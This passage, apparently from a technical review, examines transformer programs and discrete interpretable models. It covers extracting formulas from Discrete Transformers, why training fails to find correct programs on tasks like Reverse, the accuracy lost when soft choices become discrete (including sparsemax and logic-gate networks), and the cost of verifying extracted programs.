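Each head copies only one number, so tasks that cover the whole sequence need another method. The Discrete Transformer produces its answers one after another and can read its earlier answers. For a running total, it copies the next input and adds it to its last answer, so it can add up ten numbers even though no head reads more than one position at a time. It computes running totals modulo 3 the same way.

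The formula for that last task also shows how far a fitted formula can be from the rule it stands for. The rule is to add the new input to the old total and take the remainder after division by 3. The printed program has no remainder operation. It combines several fractions that happen to give the right values over a short range. Evaluating it by hand gives these results, rounded to one decimal:

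| Input plus old total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Printed formula | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

If inputs and totals are always 0, 1 or 2, their sum never exceeds 4, so the formula is correct wherever the task needs it. But it is a curve through five points, and a table with five rows would be easier to read. Similarly, the formula for whether exactly one of two bits is 1, which simplifies to x + y − 2xy, is correct for all four pairs of bits but returns −1 for the inputs 2 and 1.

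### Results and failures

The benchmark has 26 tasks, most of them from earlier work on MIPS, a method for extracting programs from recurrent neural networks (Michaud et al., *Opening the AI black box*, 2024). These networks read a sequence one element at a time. The Discrete Transformers had one or two layers, with at most four heads per layer, and trained on a million ten-element sequences per task. *Weights to Code* specifies inputs of 0 and 1 for the parity task but gives no number ranges for most of the other tasks, so it is hard to judge how general the formulas are.

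For tasks with whole-number answers, accuracy is the share of results that are right after rounding. The error in the last column is the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical distance from the correct answer. These are twelve of the tasks:

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the last two numbers | 100 | 0.00008 |
| Running total | 100 | 0.0000001 |
| Parity of the last two bits | 100 | 0.000001 |
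| Larger of the last two numbers | 100 | 0.002 |
| Running total modulo 3 | 100 | 0.0004 |
| Motion under gravity | 100 | 0.000004 |
| Binary addition | 99 | 0.149 |
| Balanced brackets | 98 | 0.145 |
| Binary division by 3 | 67 | 0.469 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 2 | 10.6 |
| Exponential moving average | not applicable | 0.0000004 |
| Height in free fall | not applicable | 0.009 |

The Discrete Transformer reached 100% on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. MIPS solved the same 20, as well as binary addition. The Discrete Transformer has a clear advantage only on the last two tasks, which use non-integer numbers that MIPS cannot handle. The selection of tasks also favours the Discrete Transformer, because the researchers left out problems whose rules PySR cannot express with its general operators, such as recognising a palindrome.

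The four failures seem to come from the trained networks rather than the extraction. The magnetic-field network had a mean squared error of 112 in training, and the square root of that, 10.6, matches the extracted program's error. The errors also match for division by 3 and are close for the other two.

*Weights to Code* does not explain why these networks failed. A plausible reason in three of the cases is that the previous answer leaves out something the next step needs, whereas a running total includes everything needed to continue it. The remainder can't be worked out from the latest digit of a binary number divided by 3, the number of open brackets can't be worked out from "not balanced", and the carry can't be worked out from a digit of a sum. A model that reads only a few numbers at each step then has to reconstruct the missing value from earlier inputs and answers.

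Replacing tables with formulas avoids the growth in rows, but the extracted code then approximates the network instead of reproducing it by construction. Formulas also don't help with words treated as separate tokens, so a language model built this way would still need categorical variables and their tables.

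## Finding a program as layers and heads are added

The hand-written programs for reversing, sorting and adding work because a person chose every gate, predicate and table to fit the others. Training has to find parts that fit together by making small adjustments to all of them at once. The number of possible programs grows quickly with k and with each added layer, but that number is a poor predictor of which parts are hard to learn.

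### Counting the possible heads

A categorical head's query, key and value each come from the m categorical variables available to it, which gives m³ options. Its predicate has k rows with k options each, which gives k^k possible predicates, so there are m³ × k^k possible heads. In the first layer, the only categorical variables are the token and the position, so m is 2. The number of possible heads is then 2³ × 8⁸, or about 134 million, at k = 8, and 2³ × 16¹⁶, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰, at k = 16.

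Every categorical head and every feed-forward layer adds a categorical variable, so there are more variables to choose from in later layers. The best 2023 model for Reverse has four categorical heads and two feed-forward layers in each layer, so m, the number of categorical variables, rises by six per layer. Lee and colleagues trained a larger model on brackets, with eight categorical heads and eight feed-forward layers in each of its six layers, so m rises by 16 per layer.

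| Layer | m, Reverse model | m³ | m, bracket model | m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 512 | 18 | 5,832 |
| 3 | 14 | 2,744 | 34 | 39,304 |
| 4 | – | – | 50 | 125,000 |
| 5 | – | – | 66 | 287,496 |
| 6 | – | – | 82 | 551,368 |

A categorical head in the third layer of the Reverse model has 343 times as many options as one in the first. Doubling k from 8 to 16 multiplies the number of options by about 1.1 trillion, so most of the growth comes from the predicates.

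The options also multiply across heads. The Reverse model has 24 heads, half of them numerical. A numerical head takes its query and key from the categorical variables and its value from the numerical ones. Not counting the feed-forward layers, the 24 heads together have about 10²²⁷ possible combinations at k = 8 and about 10⁵¹⁶ at k = 16.

### Why the count overstates the difficulty

Many of these combinations are the same program in a different form. Four categorical heads in one layer can be arranged in 24 orders without changing what the program computes. The labels a feed-forward layer writes, such as the 13 that marked a bracket error, are also arbitrary as long as later components treat them consistently. A predicate's rows for values that never occur can point anywhere. With eight tokens and k at 16, a predicate that reads tokens has eight unused rows, so each useful version has 16⁸,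 or about 4.3 billion, equivalent forms.

For a first-layer head, training adjusts 3m + k² numbers (70 at k = 8 and 262 at k = 16) instead of trying the combinations one by one. If each row of a predicate affects the answers separately, training can improve each row separately. At k = 8, it then compares eight options in each of eight rows, 64 in all, instead of 16.8 million predicates.

This works only if a change to one part improves the answers by itself. Suppose a feed-forward layer computes which position a later head should read. The layer can write 5 for "position 3" and 2 for "position 7", or the other way round. Either code works if the head's predicate uses the same one:

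| | Head treats 5 as position 3 and 2 as position 7 | Head treats 5 as position 7 and 2 as position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer writes 5 for position 3 and 2 for position 7 | right | wrong |
| Layer writes 5 for position 7 and 2 for position 3 | wrong | right |

With 16 positions, training may settle on one code for some positions and a conflicting code for others. Correcting only the layer or only the head can then make the answers worse. This is a local optimum, where no small change improves the program even though a much better one exists. Having many equivalent solutions doesn't help, because a mixture of two is usually not a solution.

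### The Reverse case study

To test which parts of a program are hard to find, Friedman and colleagues supplied part of the solution before training. They used the Reverse task with a vocabulary of 16 and a maximum length of 16, the setting in which ordinary transformer programs do badly. The task has a known solution with two layers and one head per layer, adapted from the RASP program by Weiss and colleagues.

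It works much like the reversal of "abcde" described earlier. Head 1 copies the position of the end marker to every position, a feed-forward layer subtracts the current position, and head 2 copies the token at the resulting position. For the string "abc", the values are:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | b | c | end |
| Output of head 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
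| Output of the feed-forward layer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Output of head 2 | end | c | b | a | start |

Friedman and colleagues divided the attention and reading choices into five parts: the gates of head 1, the predicate of head 1, the gates of the feed-forward layer, the gates of head 2 and the predicate of head 2. In each condition, they set some of these parts to the known solution, started the rest at random and trained the model for 100 passes through the data, instead of the usual 250. The weights inside the feed-forward layer and the final classifier always started at random. The table shows the resulting programs' token accuracy, in percent, for three starting points per condition.

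| Parts that started at random | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 99.9 | 99.9 | 80.8 |
| Gates of the feed-forward layer | 95.1 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| Predicate of head 1 | 99.1 | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| Gates of head 1 | 35.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 |
| Predicate of head 2 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 18.5 |
| Gates of head 2 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
| All five | 23.2 | 23.6 | 24.1 |

With nothing set in advance, the programs got about 24% of positions right. Guessing would give about 8%, if the vocabulary has 13 ordinary symbols besides its three markers. With all five parts set, two of the three runs reached 99.9%, so training could find the subtraction and the classifier. The third run reached only 80.8%, so even setting almost all of the solution in advance did not guarantee success.

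Friedman and colleagues conclude that training fails when a single component in either attention head is random, but not when the feed-forward layer is. The feed-forward result held in every run, although none reached 99.9%. The conclusion about attention is too strong for the predicate of head 1. One run learned this predicate and reached 99.1%, and the other two were close to the weakest run with everything set. In the other three attention conditions, no run got above 44.1%.

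The number of possible settings does not explain these results. Training failed to find a good setting for the gates of head 1 in all three runs, although there are only eight possibilities. It had much less trouble with the predicate of the same head, which has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible settings.

A likely reason is that the rows of this predicate don't depend on one another. In the known solution, every row points to the end marker. If the row for "a" is wrong, only the positions that hold "a" get the wrong length, so correcting that row helps even if other rows are still wrong. But the gates determine what all the rows refer to, so a predicate that matches the end marker is useless if the key gate selects positions instead of tokens.

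Head 2's predicate has as many possible settings as head 1's, but it must use the same label for each position as the feed-forward layer. When Friedman and colleagues set this predicate by hand, the labels were fixed and the layer only had to learn them. When both started at random, the best run reached 40.3%. This fits the two-code example, although the experiment did not examine which labels the failed models used.

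Accuracy was lower when only the gates of head 2 started at random and the rest was set by hand than when everything started at random. A nearly complete solution can therefore be a worse starting point than a random one. Training could change the parts set by hand, but it did not reach a better program from there.

When the gates have eight possible settings, someone could train a separate model for each one and keep the best. The 24-head Reverse model has about 4 × 10⁵³ combinations of gate settings, which is too many to train a model for each.

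Training does link components in practice, more often through the values that heads copy than through their queries or keys. In Friedman and colleagues' three-layer programs, 75% of the categorical heads in the third layer copied a value that an earlier head or feed-forward layer had computed. Only 38% used a computed variable as the query, and 16% used one as the key. Head 2 in the Reverse solution depends on a computed query.

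### Whether training is the main obstacle

Friedman and colleagues regard optimisation as the main obstacle, because training often fails to find perfect programs that a person can write. They also note that their restricted components may be able to represent fewer computations than those of a standard transformer.

The argument is convincing for Reverse. The known solution needs two attention heads and one feed-forward layer, far fewer than the models that failed to learn the task had. Two runs that started close to the solution also ended with an almost perfect program.

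A transformer program with enough layers and tables can compute any function of strings that have a maximum length. Its heads can copy every symbol to every position, and its two-input tables can then work like the logic gates in a computer chip. A perfect program therefore exists for every task in the benchmark, but training can find one only if it is small enough to fit into the model.

The table compares the sizes of six programs that Lee and colleagues wrote by hand with those of the models that Friedman and colleagues searched in 2023. The models had up to three layers, at most four categorical and four numerical heads per layer, and lookup tables with two inputs.

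| Task | Layers | Categorical heads per layer | Numerical heads per layer | Fits the 2023 models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Reverse | 2 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Sort | 3 | 0 | one per symbol | no, five symbols need five heads |
| One bracket type | 6 | 1 | 2 | no, too many layers |
| Two bracket types | 6 | 1 | 4 | no, too many layers |
| Frequency ranking | 2 | one per symbol | one per symbol | no, its table has too many inputs |

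The last column doesn't predict which tasks are hard to learn. The 2023 models reached more than 99% token accuracy on both bracket tasks, although the hand-written programs would not fit into them. Reverse has a solution that fits easily, but accuracy on it falls sharply as the vocabulary and length grow. A trained program can pass most tests with shortcuts that no person would write, and the hand-written programs may not be the smallest perfect ones. For Sort they probably aren't, at least on short strings, since a program with three layers, two heads per layer and no numerical heads reached 99.99% token accuracy.

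Training the same architecture repeatedly gives a cleaner test, because one perfect run shows that the architecture can represent a perfect program. Lee and colleagues did this for Double histogram, using four layers, each with 16 heads and eight feed-forward layers, and training data with a wider spread of counts. From five starting points, the final programs got 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100.00% of test sequences right. Since the model was the same size every time, the failures came from training. Much of the accuracy in these runs was lost late in training, as the choices became discrete.

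Frequency ranking also shows a problem with training. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of training strings from 16,200 to 40,500, average token accuracy fell from 81.78% to 69.16%, and every run with more data scored below every run with less. A limit on what the model can represent could lower accuracy in both cases, but it would not explain why accuracy fell with more data. Such a limit may still exist for this task, since nobody has published a perfect ranking program within the size of the trained models, and the hand-written one depends on a table that grows roughly as N^V.

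The two obstacles also affect each other. Without "less than", a sorting program needs several components instead of one, and training has to make them all work together. Richer predicates might make good programs easier to find, even if they make nothing new possible in principle. However, the preliminary trials in 2023 found about the same accuracy with them.

### What extra layers and heads achieved

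Giving a model more components than it needs could make training easier, because each extra head starts from its own random settings and may start close to something useful. The best 2023 programs for Reverse and Sort had three layers with eight heads each, while the RASP solutions need two layers with one head each. The comparison is a little unfair for Sort, because the RASP solution uses "less than".

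In the later grid by Lee and colleagues, the best programs for Reverse, Sort and both bracket tasks all had 16 heads per layer, the most the grid allowed. The Reverse program had 64 heads across four layers. It was 99.79% accurate on whole sequences in the smallest setting, but it turned 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. The known two-head solution reverses that string correctly, so the larger model had probably learned something other than the general method.

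Extra heads also seem to help on Reverse in the harder setting, but not enough to solve the task. In experiments by Sochirca and colleagues, a program with three layers and eight heads per layer reached 42.06%, compared with about 24% for the two-layer model that started entirely at random. The two-layer model trained for fewer passes, so the extra heads may not account for the whole difference.

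Spare components do little harm on easy tasks. *Weights to Code* tests the Discrete Transformer with one to four layers and up to eight heads and eight feed-forward networks per layer on three tasks: the sum of the last two numbers, the parity of the last two bits and the motion of a spring. Once the model had the minimum number of parts for a task, training reliably brought the error close to zero. The paper reports that redundant parts enlarged the search space and added noise, which could make training less stable. Lowering the temperature more slowly helped, because competing parts had more time to settle. These tasks need only one or two heads, so the tests don't establish whether a slower temperature schedule would also help when many components have to work together.

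### Six layers for brackets

The hand-written bracket programs suggested a direct test of extra depth. They need six layers, and no model in the grid had more than four. Lee and colleagues therefore trained six-layer models with 16 heads and eight feed-forward layers per layer, from five starting points for each task. They measured sequence accuracy on 2,000 test strings of 15 brackets plus a start marker:

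| | One bracket type (Dyck-1) | Two bracket types (Dyck-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in the grid | 98.60 (four layers) | 95.75 (two layers) |
| Six layers, run 1 | 97.55 | 81.90 |
| Six layers, run 2 | 97.20 | 91.70 |
| Six layers, run 3 | 90.15 | 86.50 |
| Six layers, run 4 | 96.05 | 84.40 |
| Six layers, run 5 | 94.95 | 96.50 |
| Average of the six-layer runs | 95.18 | 88.20 |

With one bracket type, every six-layer model did worse than the best grid model. With two types, one of the five did better, by 0.75 points. On 2,000 strings, that is a difference of 15 strings, which could easily be chance.

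The comparison favours the grid, because its best model came from 240 candidates per task and the best six-layer model from only five, so the six-layer averages may be no worse than those of typical smaller models. Even with enough layers and heads, the hand-written solution may not fit, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the number of table inputs and the size of the variables also matter. But none of the deeper models clearly improved, as at least some should have if a lack of layers had been the main problem.

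Ordinary transformers, which have no discrete gates or predicates, can have a similar problem. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to work out which points in a graph can reach one another. With suitable training data, the models learned a method in which each layer extends the set of points reachable from every point. The number of points this method can cover grows exponentially with the number of layers. But the models had more difficulty learning the task as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not solve this. So the constraints of a transformer program are probably not the only reason extra capacity fails to produce a better method.

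### Repeating the search

Since the starting point matters so much, the simplest remedy is to train many models and keep the best. Lee and colleagues did this on a larger scale than earlier work in their grid of 2,160 models, which had one to four layers, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads and 2, 4 or 8 feed-forward layers in each. The wide spread in sequence accuracy between starting points on Double histogram also appeared, to a lesser degree, on two other tasks:

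| Task | Lowest sequence accuracy (%) | Highest sequence accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 32.0 | 97.5 |
| Addition with hints | 24.0 | 39.7 |
| Frequency ranking | 6.7 | 19.1 |

The best frequency-ranking program in the main results has a sequence accuracy of 16.45%, lower than the 19.1% in this table, because Lee and colleagues selected it by token accuracy. The result can therefore also depend on how researchers choose among the runs.

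Lee and colleagues estimate that the grid took 260 to 415 hours of GPU time, or about 7 to 12 minutes per model. This is a rough figure because they calculated it from the duration of other runs and assumed that 16 training processes shared each GPU. The ten six-layer bracket models took about 2.8 hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU.

With runs this short, repeating the search is practical as long as good programs are not too rare. For Sort, one of about 30 retraining runs produced a model that sorted all 19,530 possible short strings correctly. Those runs used several different mixes of training data, so one in 30 is not a true success rate. But if the chance were one in 30 per run, 30 runs would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one such model. If the chance fell to one in a million for a larger task, finding one good program would take about a million runs on average.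 At seven minutes each, those runs would take 13 years of GPU time, and larger models would take longer to train.

Programs can also be searched for directly. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* presents an algorithm that learns programs from examples in C-RASP, a simple language for computations that transformers can express. The algorithm uses local search, which makes small changes to a candidate program and keeps the ones that help. This avoids the soft model and the gradients, but two parts that only work together could still be hard to find, because changing one without the other would not help.

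## Accuracy lost when soft choices become discrete

Gradient descent trains a soft model, in which every gate and predicate row is a blend of options. Only a hard model, which uses a single option for each, can become a program. A soft model can solve a task almost perfectly and still yield a program that fails it once each blend is replaced with one option.

### What a blend can do that a single choice cannot

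Suppose two variables, A and B, each hold 0 or 1, and the model has to say whether they are equal. In the soft model, one head's value gate puts 60% of its weight on A and 40% on B. The head's output then contains the number 0.6 × A + 0.4 × B, which differs for all four combinations:

| A | B | Blend in the soft model | Value if the gate selects A | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
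| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | different |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | different |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | same |

A later feed-forward layer can learn to output "different" whenever this number is well away from both 0 and 1, and it will always be right. In the hard model, the gate selects only A, so the number is always 0 or 1. The layer then outputs "same" every time and is wrong in half of the cases, and selecting only B would be just as bad.

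A correct discrete program exists, because a feed-forward layer can read A and B directly. But as long as the blend gives the right answers, the training loss does not favour that program.

Lowering the temperature is supposed to remove such blends before the end. Under the standard schedule, the temperature falls by about 2.3% with each pass through the data. The table shows how this affects a choice between two options whose scores differ by 1, leaving out the random noise that the sampling adds:

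| Pass | Temperature | Weight of the higher-scoring option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 58% |
| 48 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 101 | 0.3 | 97% |
| 149 | 0.1 | 99.995% |
| 250 | 0.01 | practically 100% |

A low temperature puts almost all the weight in each sampled blend on one option, but it doesn't affect which option that is. Because of the noise, the lower-scoring option in this example still gets the most weight in about 27% of training steps at any temperature. The two scores have to move further apart before the higher-scoring option gets the most weight in nearly every step.

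As the blends disappear, the later layers have to adjust to different inputs. They may find another solution, or the model may get stuck in a local optimum worse than its earlier soft solution.

### Two losses in one addition run

Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy lost by converting a soft model immediately and by continuing to cool it. Their addition model had four layers, each with 24 heads and eight feed-forward layers, and they trained it for 500 passes. They extracted a program from a copy saved after pass 71, when the soft model performed best.

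| Model | Score (%) | What had to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft model after 71 passes | 90.50 | all answer digits and fillers |
| Program extracted from that model | 14.16 | all answer digits |
| Same run after 500 passes | 56.12 | all answer digits and fillers |

The first loss comes from conversion alone, since the soft model and the extracted program have the same trained weights. If the usual schedule was stretched over 500 passes, the temperature at pass 71 was still about 1.3, so many choices were probably far from discrete. The second loss of 34.38 points built up as training continued and the choices became discrete. The final model was still much better than the program from pass 71, so the later layers must have adapted to a large part of the change.

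The scores are not fully comparable, because the test of the extracted program ignored the fillers. But this can't explain the drop to 14.16%, because ignoring fillers makes a test easier. Any sum that is completely right when fillers are counted is also right without them.

The soft score was also a poor predictor of which run would end best, since the highest final score in this set, 69.60%, came from a different starting point than the highest soft peak. Longer training did not obviously help either. The 76.30% program described earlier had the same numbers of layers, heads and feed-forward layers but trained for only 150 passes. Other settings may have differed, so this is only weak evidence against slow cooling.

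The soft models did even better on Double histogram, where all five starting points in the experiment with extra training data reached a peak soft sequence accuracy above 99.89%. Only one produced a final program with 100% accuracy, and the other four lost between 3 and 68 points when their choices became discrete. Soft accuracy could hardly have predicted which ones would lose accuracy, since all five peaks were nearly the same.

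### From softmax to sparsemax

One of the three changes in Adaptive Transformer Programs, the 2025 method by Lai-Dang and colleagues, is meant to make this transition smoother. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into weights, never gives an option a weight of exactly zero, but sparsemax can. It subtracts the same number from every score, set so that the weights add up to 1, and replaces negative results with 0.

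In the following example, the scores have already been divided by the temperature, and sparsemax subtracts 0.55 from each:

| Option | Score | Softmax | Sparsemax | Equal mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 48% | 65% | 57% |
| B | 0.9 | 36% | 35% | 35% |
| C | 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 8% |

Lai-Dang and colleagues begin training with softmax, so that the model tries many options, and move to sparsemax as the temperature τ falls from τ₁ to τ₂:

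```
α       = (τ₁ − τ) / (τ₁ − τ₂)
weights = (1 − α) × softmax + α × sparsemax
```

The share of sparsemax, α, is 0 at τ₁ and 1 at τ₂, so the model drops weak options while it can still adapt to losing them. An option gets no training signal in a step where its weight is zero, so a good option can stay excluded unless the noise gives it weight again.

To test the change, Lai-Dang and colleagues trained programs on Most frequent with every combination of their three changes. The other two are position-aware attention, described earlier, and uncertainty-aware attention, which combines a head's matching rule with learned scores. Arranging the results in pairs isolates the effect of the move to sparsemax:

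| Other changes included | Accuracy with softmax only (%) | Accuracy with the move to sparsemax (%) | Lines of code, softmax only | Lines of code, with the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.44 | 73.61 | 1,334 | 920 |
| Position-aware attention | 76.26 | 75.01 | 1,028 | 939 |
| Uncertainty-aware attention | 77.34 | 78.25 | 896 | 850 |
| Both | 78.62 | 80.80 | 938 | 894 |

On this task, switching to sparsemax shortened the program in all four pairs but did not consistently improve accuracy. Accuracy fell in two pairs and rose in the other two, with an average change of about −0.2 points. The results don't show whether sparsemax reduced the accuracy lost when soft choices become discrete, because Lai-Dang and colleagues report only one accuracy for each program.

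The appendix claims that using sparsemax throughout training gives lower accuracy than using softmax throughout. But the experiment it cites doesn't include a run with sparsemax alone, so no published numbers support the claim.

### Why the rebuilt version does not settle the matter

The version that Lee and colleagues rebuilt scored, as described earlier, almost 17 points below ordinary transformer programs on frequency ranking, which is hard to put down to luck. But the setup differed from the original in several ways:

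| | Lai-Dang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| Heads per layer | 4 or 8 | 16 |
| Feed-forward layers per layer | 2 or 4 | 2 |
| Training strings | 10,000 | 16,200 for the ordinary programs |
| Maximum length | 8 in the main text, 16 in the appendix | 8 |
| Reported score | best setting found in a search | average of five starting points |

The description of the method also allows more than one implementation. Lai-Dang and colleagues don't give values for τ₁ and τ₂. Their appendix sets α to 1 above τ₁ and to 0 below τ₂, the reverse of what the formula gives at those temperatures. Followed literally, the appendix would bring back pure softmax at the end of training. The rebuilt version also included all three changes, so its low score could come from the new attention heads and have little to do with sparsemax.

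Lee and colleagues tried another schedule with three temperature cycles, starting from 2.0 instead of 3.0. Raising the temperature again could undo earlier poor choices, but average token accuracy on frequency ranking was only 55.38%. They did not separate the effect of the schedule from that of the data, so the result doesn't rule out reheating in general.

A third attempt was entropy regularisation, the penalty used in the addition experiments described earlier. It increases the training loss when a choice is spread more evenly over its options. It improved results from the two weakest starting points but worsened them from the strongest. None of these remedies has reliably prevented the drop in accuracy.

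### The same gap in logic-gate networks

Logic-gate networks have a similar problem on a much larger scale. Each neuron computes one of the 16 possible functions of two bits, such as AND or OR. During training, it outputs a weighted blend of all 16. Afterwards it keeps only the function with the highest weight, so the network becomes a circuit that can run on very simple hardware.

*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) describes the loss from this last step as minimal, but notes that earlier networks had worked well only up to six layers. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found a larger loss on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their standard network had 12 layers of 256,000 neurons, and its accuracy fell by about 3% when the gates became discrete. In deeper networks, the loss was larger and took longer to shrink.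 Almost half the neurons had not settled on a function, many of them in the early layers. The standard network was still improving when its 48 hours of training ended, so more time might have reduced the loss.

Yousefi and colleagues reduced the gap by 98% with two changes. They added the same kind of random noise to the scores that transformer programs already use, and they had each neuron pass on the output of a single function instead of a blend. Gradient descent can't adjust a single choice directly, so they calculated the adjustments as if the neuron had used a blend, a technique called a straight-through estimator. The noise reduced the gap by itself, and the single choices reduced it further but slowed training slightly. With both changes, the gap stayed small at every depth they tried.

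The temperature still mattered, although it now affected only the adjustments. The best accuracy was 54.7% at a temperature of 0.01, between 56.6% and 57.8% at temperatures from 0.05 to 1.0, and 49.0% at 2.0. Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, reports a more serious failure in the noisy version, whose accuracy collapsed at low temperatures. Making single choices without noise during training removes the mismatch, because the network trains with the same functions it keeps afterwards. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) proposes two temperatures, a low one for choosing the function and a high one for calculating the adjustments, so that more of the 16 functions keep receiving a training signal.

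### When the most probable option is the wrong one

A different problem is that the option with the highest weight may not be the one closest to the blend. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, give the example of a neuron with a weight of 0.4 on "copy A", 0.3 on "copy B" and 0.3 on "A or B":

| A | B | Blend | "Copy A" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
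| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard rule selects "copy A" because it has the highest weight, but "A or B" is closer to what the neuron was computing. Rüttgers and colleagues therefore train the four outputs of each neuron directly and round each one to 0 or 1, which gives "A or B" here. Their method also trains only four numbers per neuron instead of 16.

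Making soft choices discrete can add up to a large error even when each choice is almost certain. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves this with a network whose output depends on the sum of many neurons. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have 99% of their weight on "always 0" and 1% on "always 1". The soft sum is 10, but if every neuron takes its most probable option, the sum is 0. Setting ten neurons to 1 would give the right result, but no neuron's own weights indicate that it should be an exception.

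Gerlach also tested whether it helps to fix the gates before training ends, so that the rest of the network can adapt. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for three networks:

| When training fixed the gates | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 64.63 | 67.67 | 59.29 |
| All at once, partway through | 66.41 | 69.26 | 60.50 |
| One by one, once each gate's weights had settled | 64.11 | 68.47 | 59.97 |
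| One by one, by predicted effect on the loss | 66.25 | 69.34 | 60.76 |

Fixing all the gates at once partway through gained 1.2 to 1.8 points, and the more careful method based on predicted effects did about as well. Waiting for each gate to settle was less reliable. Gerlach found that how evenly a gate's weight was spread only weakly predicted how much harm fixing it would do, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 depending on the layer and network.

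### What carries over to attention

Transformer programs lose much more accuracy than logic-gate networks do. One reason may be that an image classifier sums the outputs of thousands of neurons, so a few wrong gates barely change the result. A program for Double histogram has far fewer parts, and one wrong gate can make a head read a variable that its predicate was not trained for. Sequence accuracy is also a stricter measure, because one wrong position makes the whole answer count as wrong. The 3% loss on photographs is therefore not evidence that larger transformer programs would lose less.

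Attention adds another soft choice. A categorical head in the soft model can average the values at several positions, while the hard model must copy the value from one. Settling every gate and predicate does not remove this difference, because several positions can still match equally well.

The straight-through estimator seems worth trying because, in this section's first example, the feed-forward layer would never receive 0.4 or 0.6 and so could not learn to rely on them. But the estimator would not solve the search problem. On Reverse, training failed to find the right gates for an attention head even when it could blend the options, and a model that tries one option at a time might have more trouble finding them.

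When several variables contain the same information, a gate's highest weight could fall on a different variable that contributes less to the blend than the copies do together. If a gate gives 0.4 to one variable and 0.3 each to two copies of another, the copies supply 60% of the blend, but the gate selects the first variable once the choice is made discrete. This becomes more likely as models get more heads, since some may learn to fetch the same token. Predicate rows should not have this problem, because each option stands for a different key value.

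Small leftover weights are a particular risk for counting heads, which add up all matches, so the error can grow with the length of the text. Suppose a soft predicate gives "a" a weight of 99% and "b" a weight of 1%. In a string of length 8 with seven b's, the b's add 0.07 to the count, which can be too small to matter to later layers. With 100 b's, they add 1. Later layers may have come to depend on that extra amount in training, so removing it by making the predicate discrete can reduce accuracy.

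Fixing the choices early may work better for transformer programs than for logic-gate networks. As Yousefi and colleagues point out, the functions in a logic-gate network have no weights of their own to retrain, whereas a transformer program still has the weights of its feed-forward layers and final classifier. The Reverse case study suggests that training those weights can be enough when the gates and predicates start out right. If the gates are wrong when they are fixed, retraining can only adapt the rest of the program to the wrong variables.

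## The cost of checking and reading larger programs

After a script writes the Python code, someone still has to check whether the program solves its task. Even a program that exactly matches the hard model may be incorrect, because the hard model's own answers may be wrong.

Equivalence and correctness also take different amounts of work to establish. The script achieves equivalence by writing out every predicate and table, so the work depends on the size of the tables, regardless of how many strings the program may receive. Checking correctness requires covering the strings themselves, and their number grows exponentially with length.

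Checking that a program is correct also requires a specification, which gives the right answer for every input independently of the training data. Lee and colleagues wrote one for each of their nine tasks. It is hard to see how anyone could write one for labelling names in news text, because the right label depends on what the words refer to. A checker could still test narrower properties, such as whether a program ever labels "the" as a person.

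A result also applies only to the version of the model that was checked. Lee and colleagues report their highest sequence accuracy for frequency ranking, 57.60%, for a soft model, so the extracted program may do worse. Their full checks of the retrained Histogram and Sort models covered the hard models. Those results apply to the Python code only because it is exactly equivalent to the hard models, and only if the extraction script has no bugs.

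### Running every input

The most direct check runs the program on every permitted input. In the small version of Histogram, a string has one to seven values, and each value is one of six symbols. There are 6 strings of length one, 36 of length two and so on up to 279,936 of length seven, which makes 335,922 in all. The table shows how this number grows, along with the time a check would take at a million strings per second:

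| Symbols | Most values in a string | Total length with start marker | Possible strings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 335,922 | 0.3 seconds |
| 16 | 7 | 8 | 286 million | 5 minutes |
| 6 | 15 | 16 | 564 billion | 6.5 days |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 39,000 years |

Some tasks have far fewer inputs. There are only 32,768 strings of 15 brackets with one type of bracket, but about 1.07 billion with two types. Adding numbers of one or two digits has 12,100 inputs, including those with leading zeros. Language has far more, with about 10¹²⁰ possible sentences of up to 30 words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

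Testing a random sample of strings takes less computation than testing all of them, but it can miss many errors. If a program gets 2,000 random strings right, one can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.15% of all strings. With 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible strings, it could still fail on almost two quadrillion of them.

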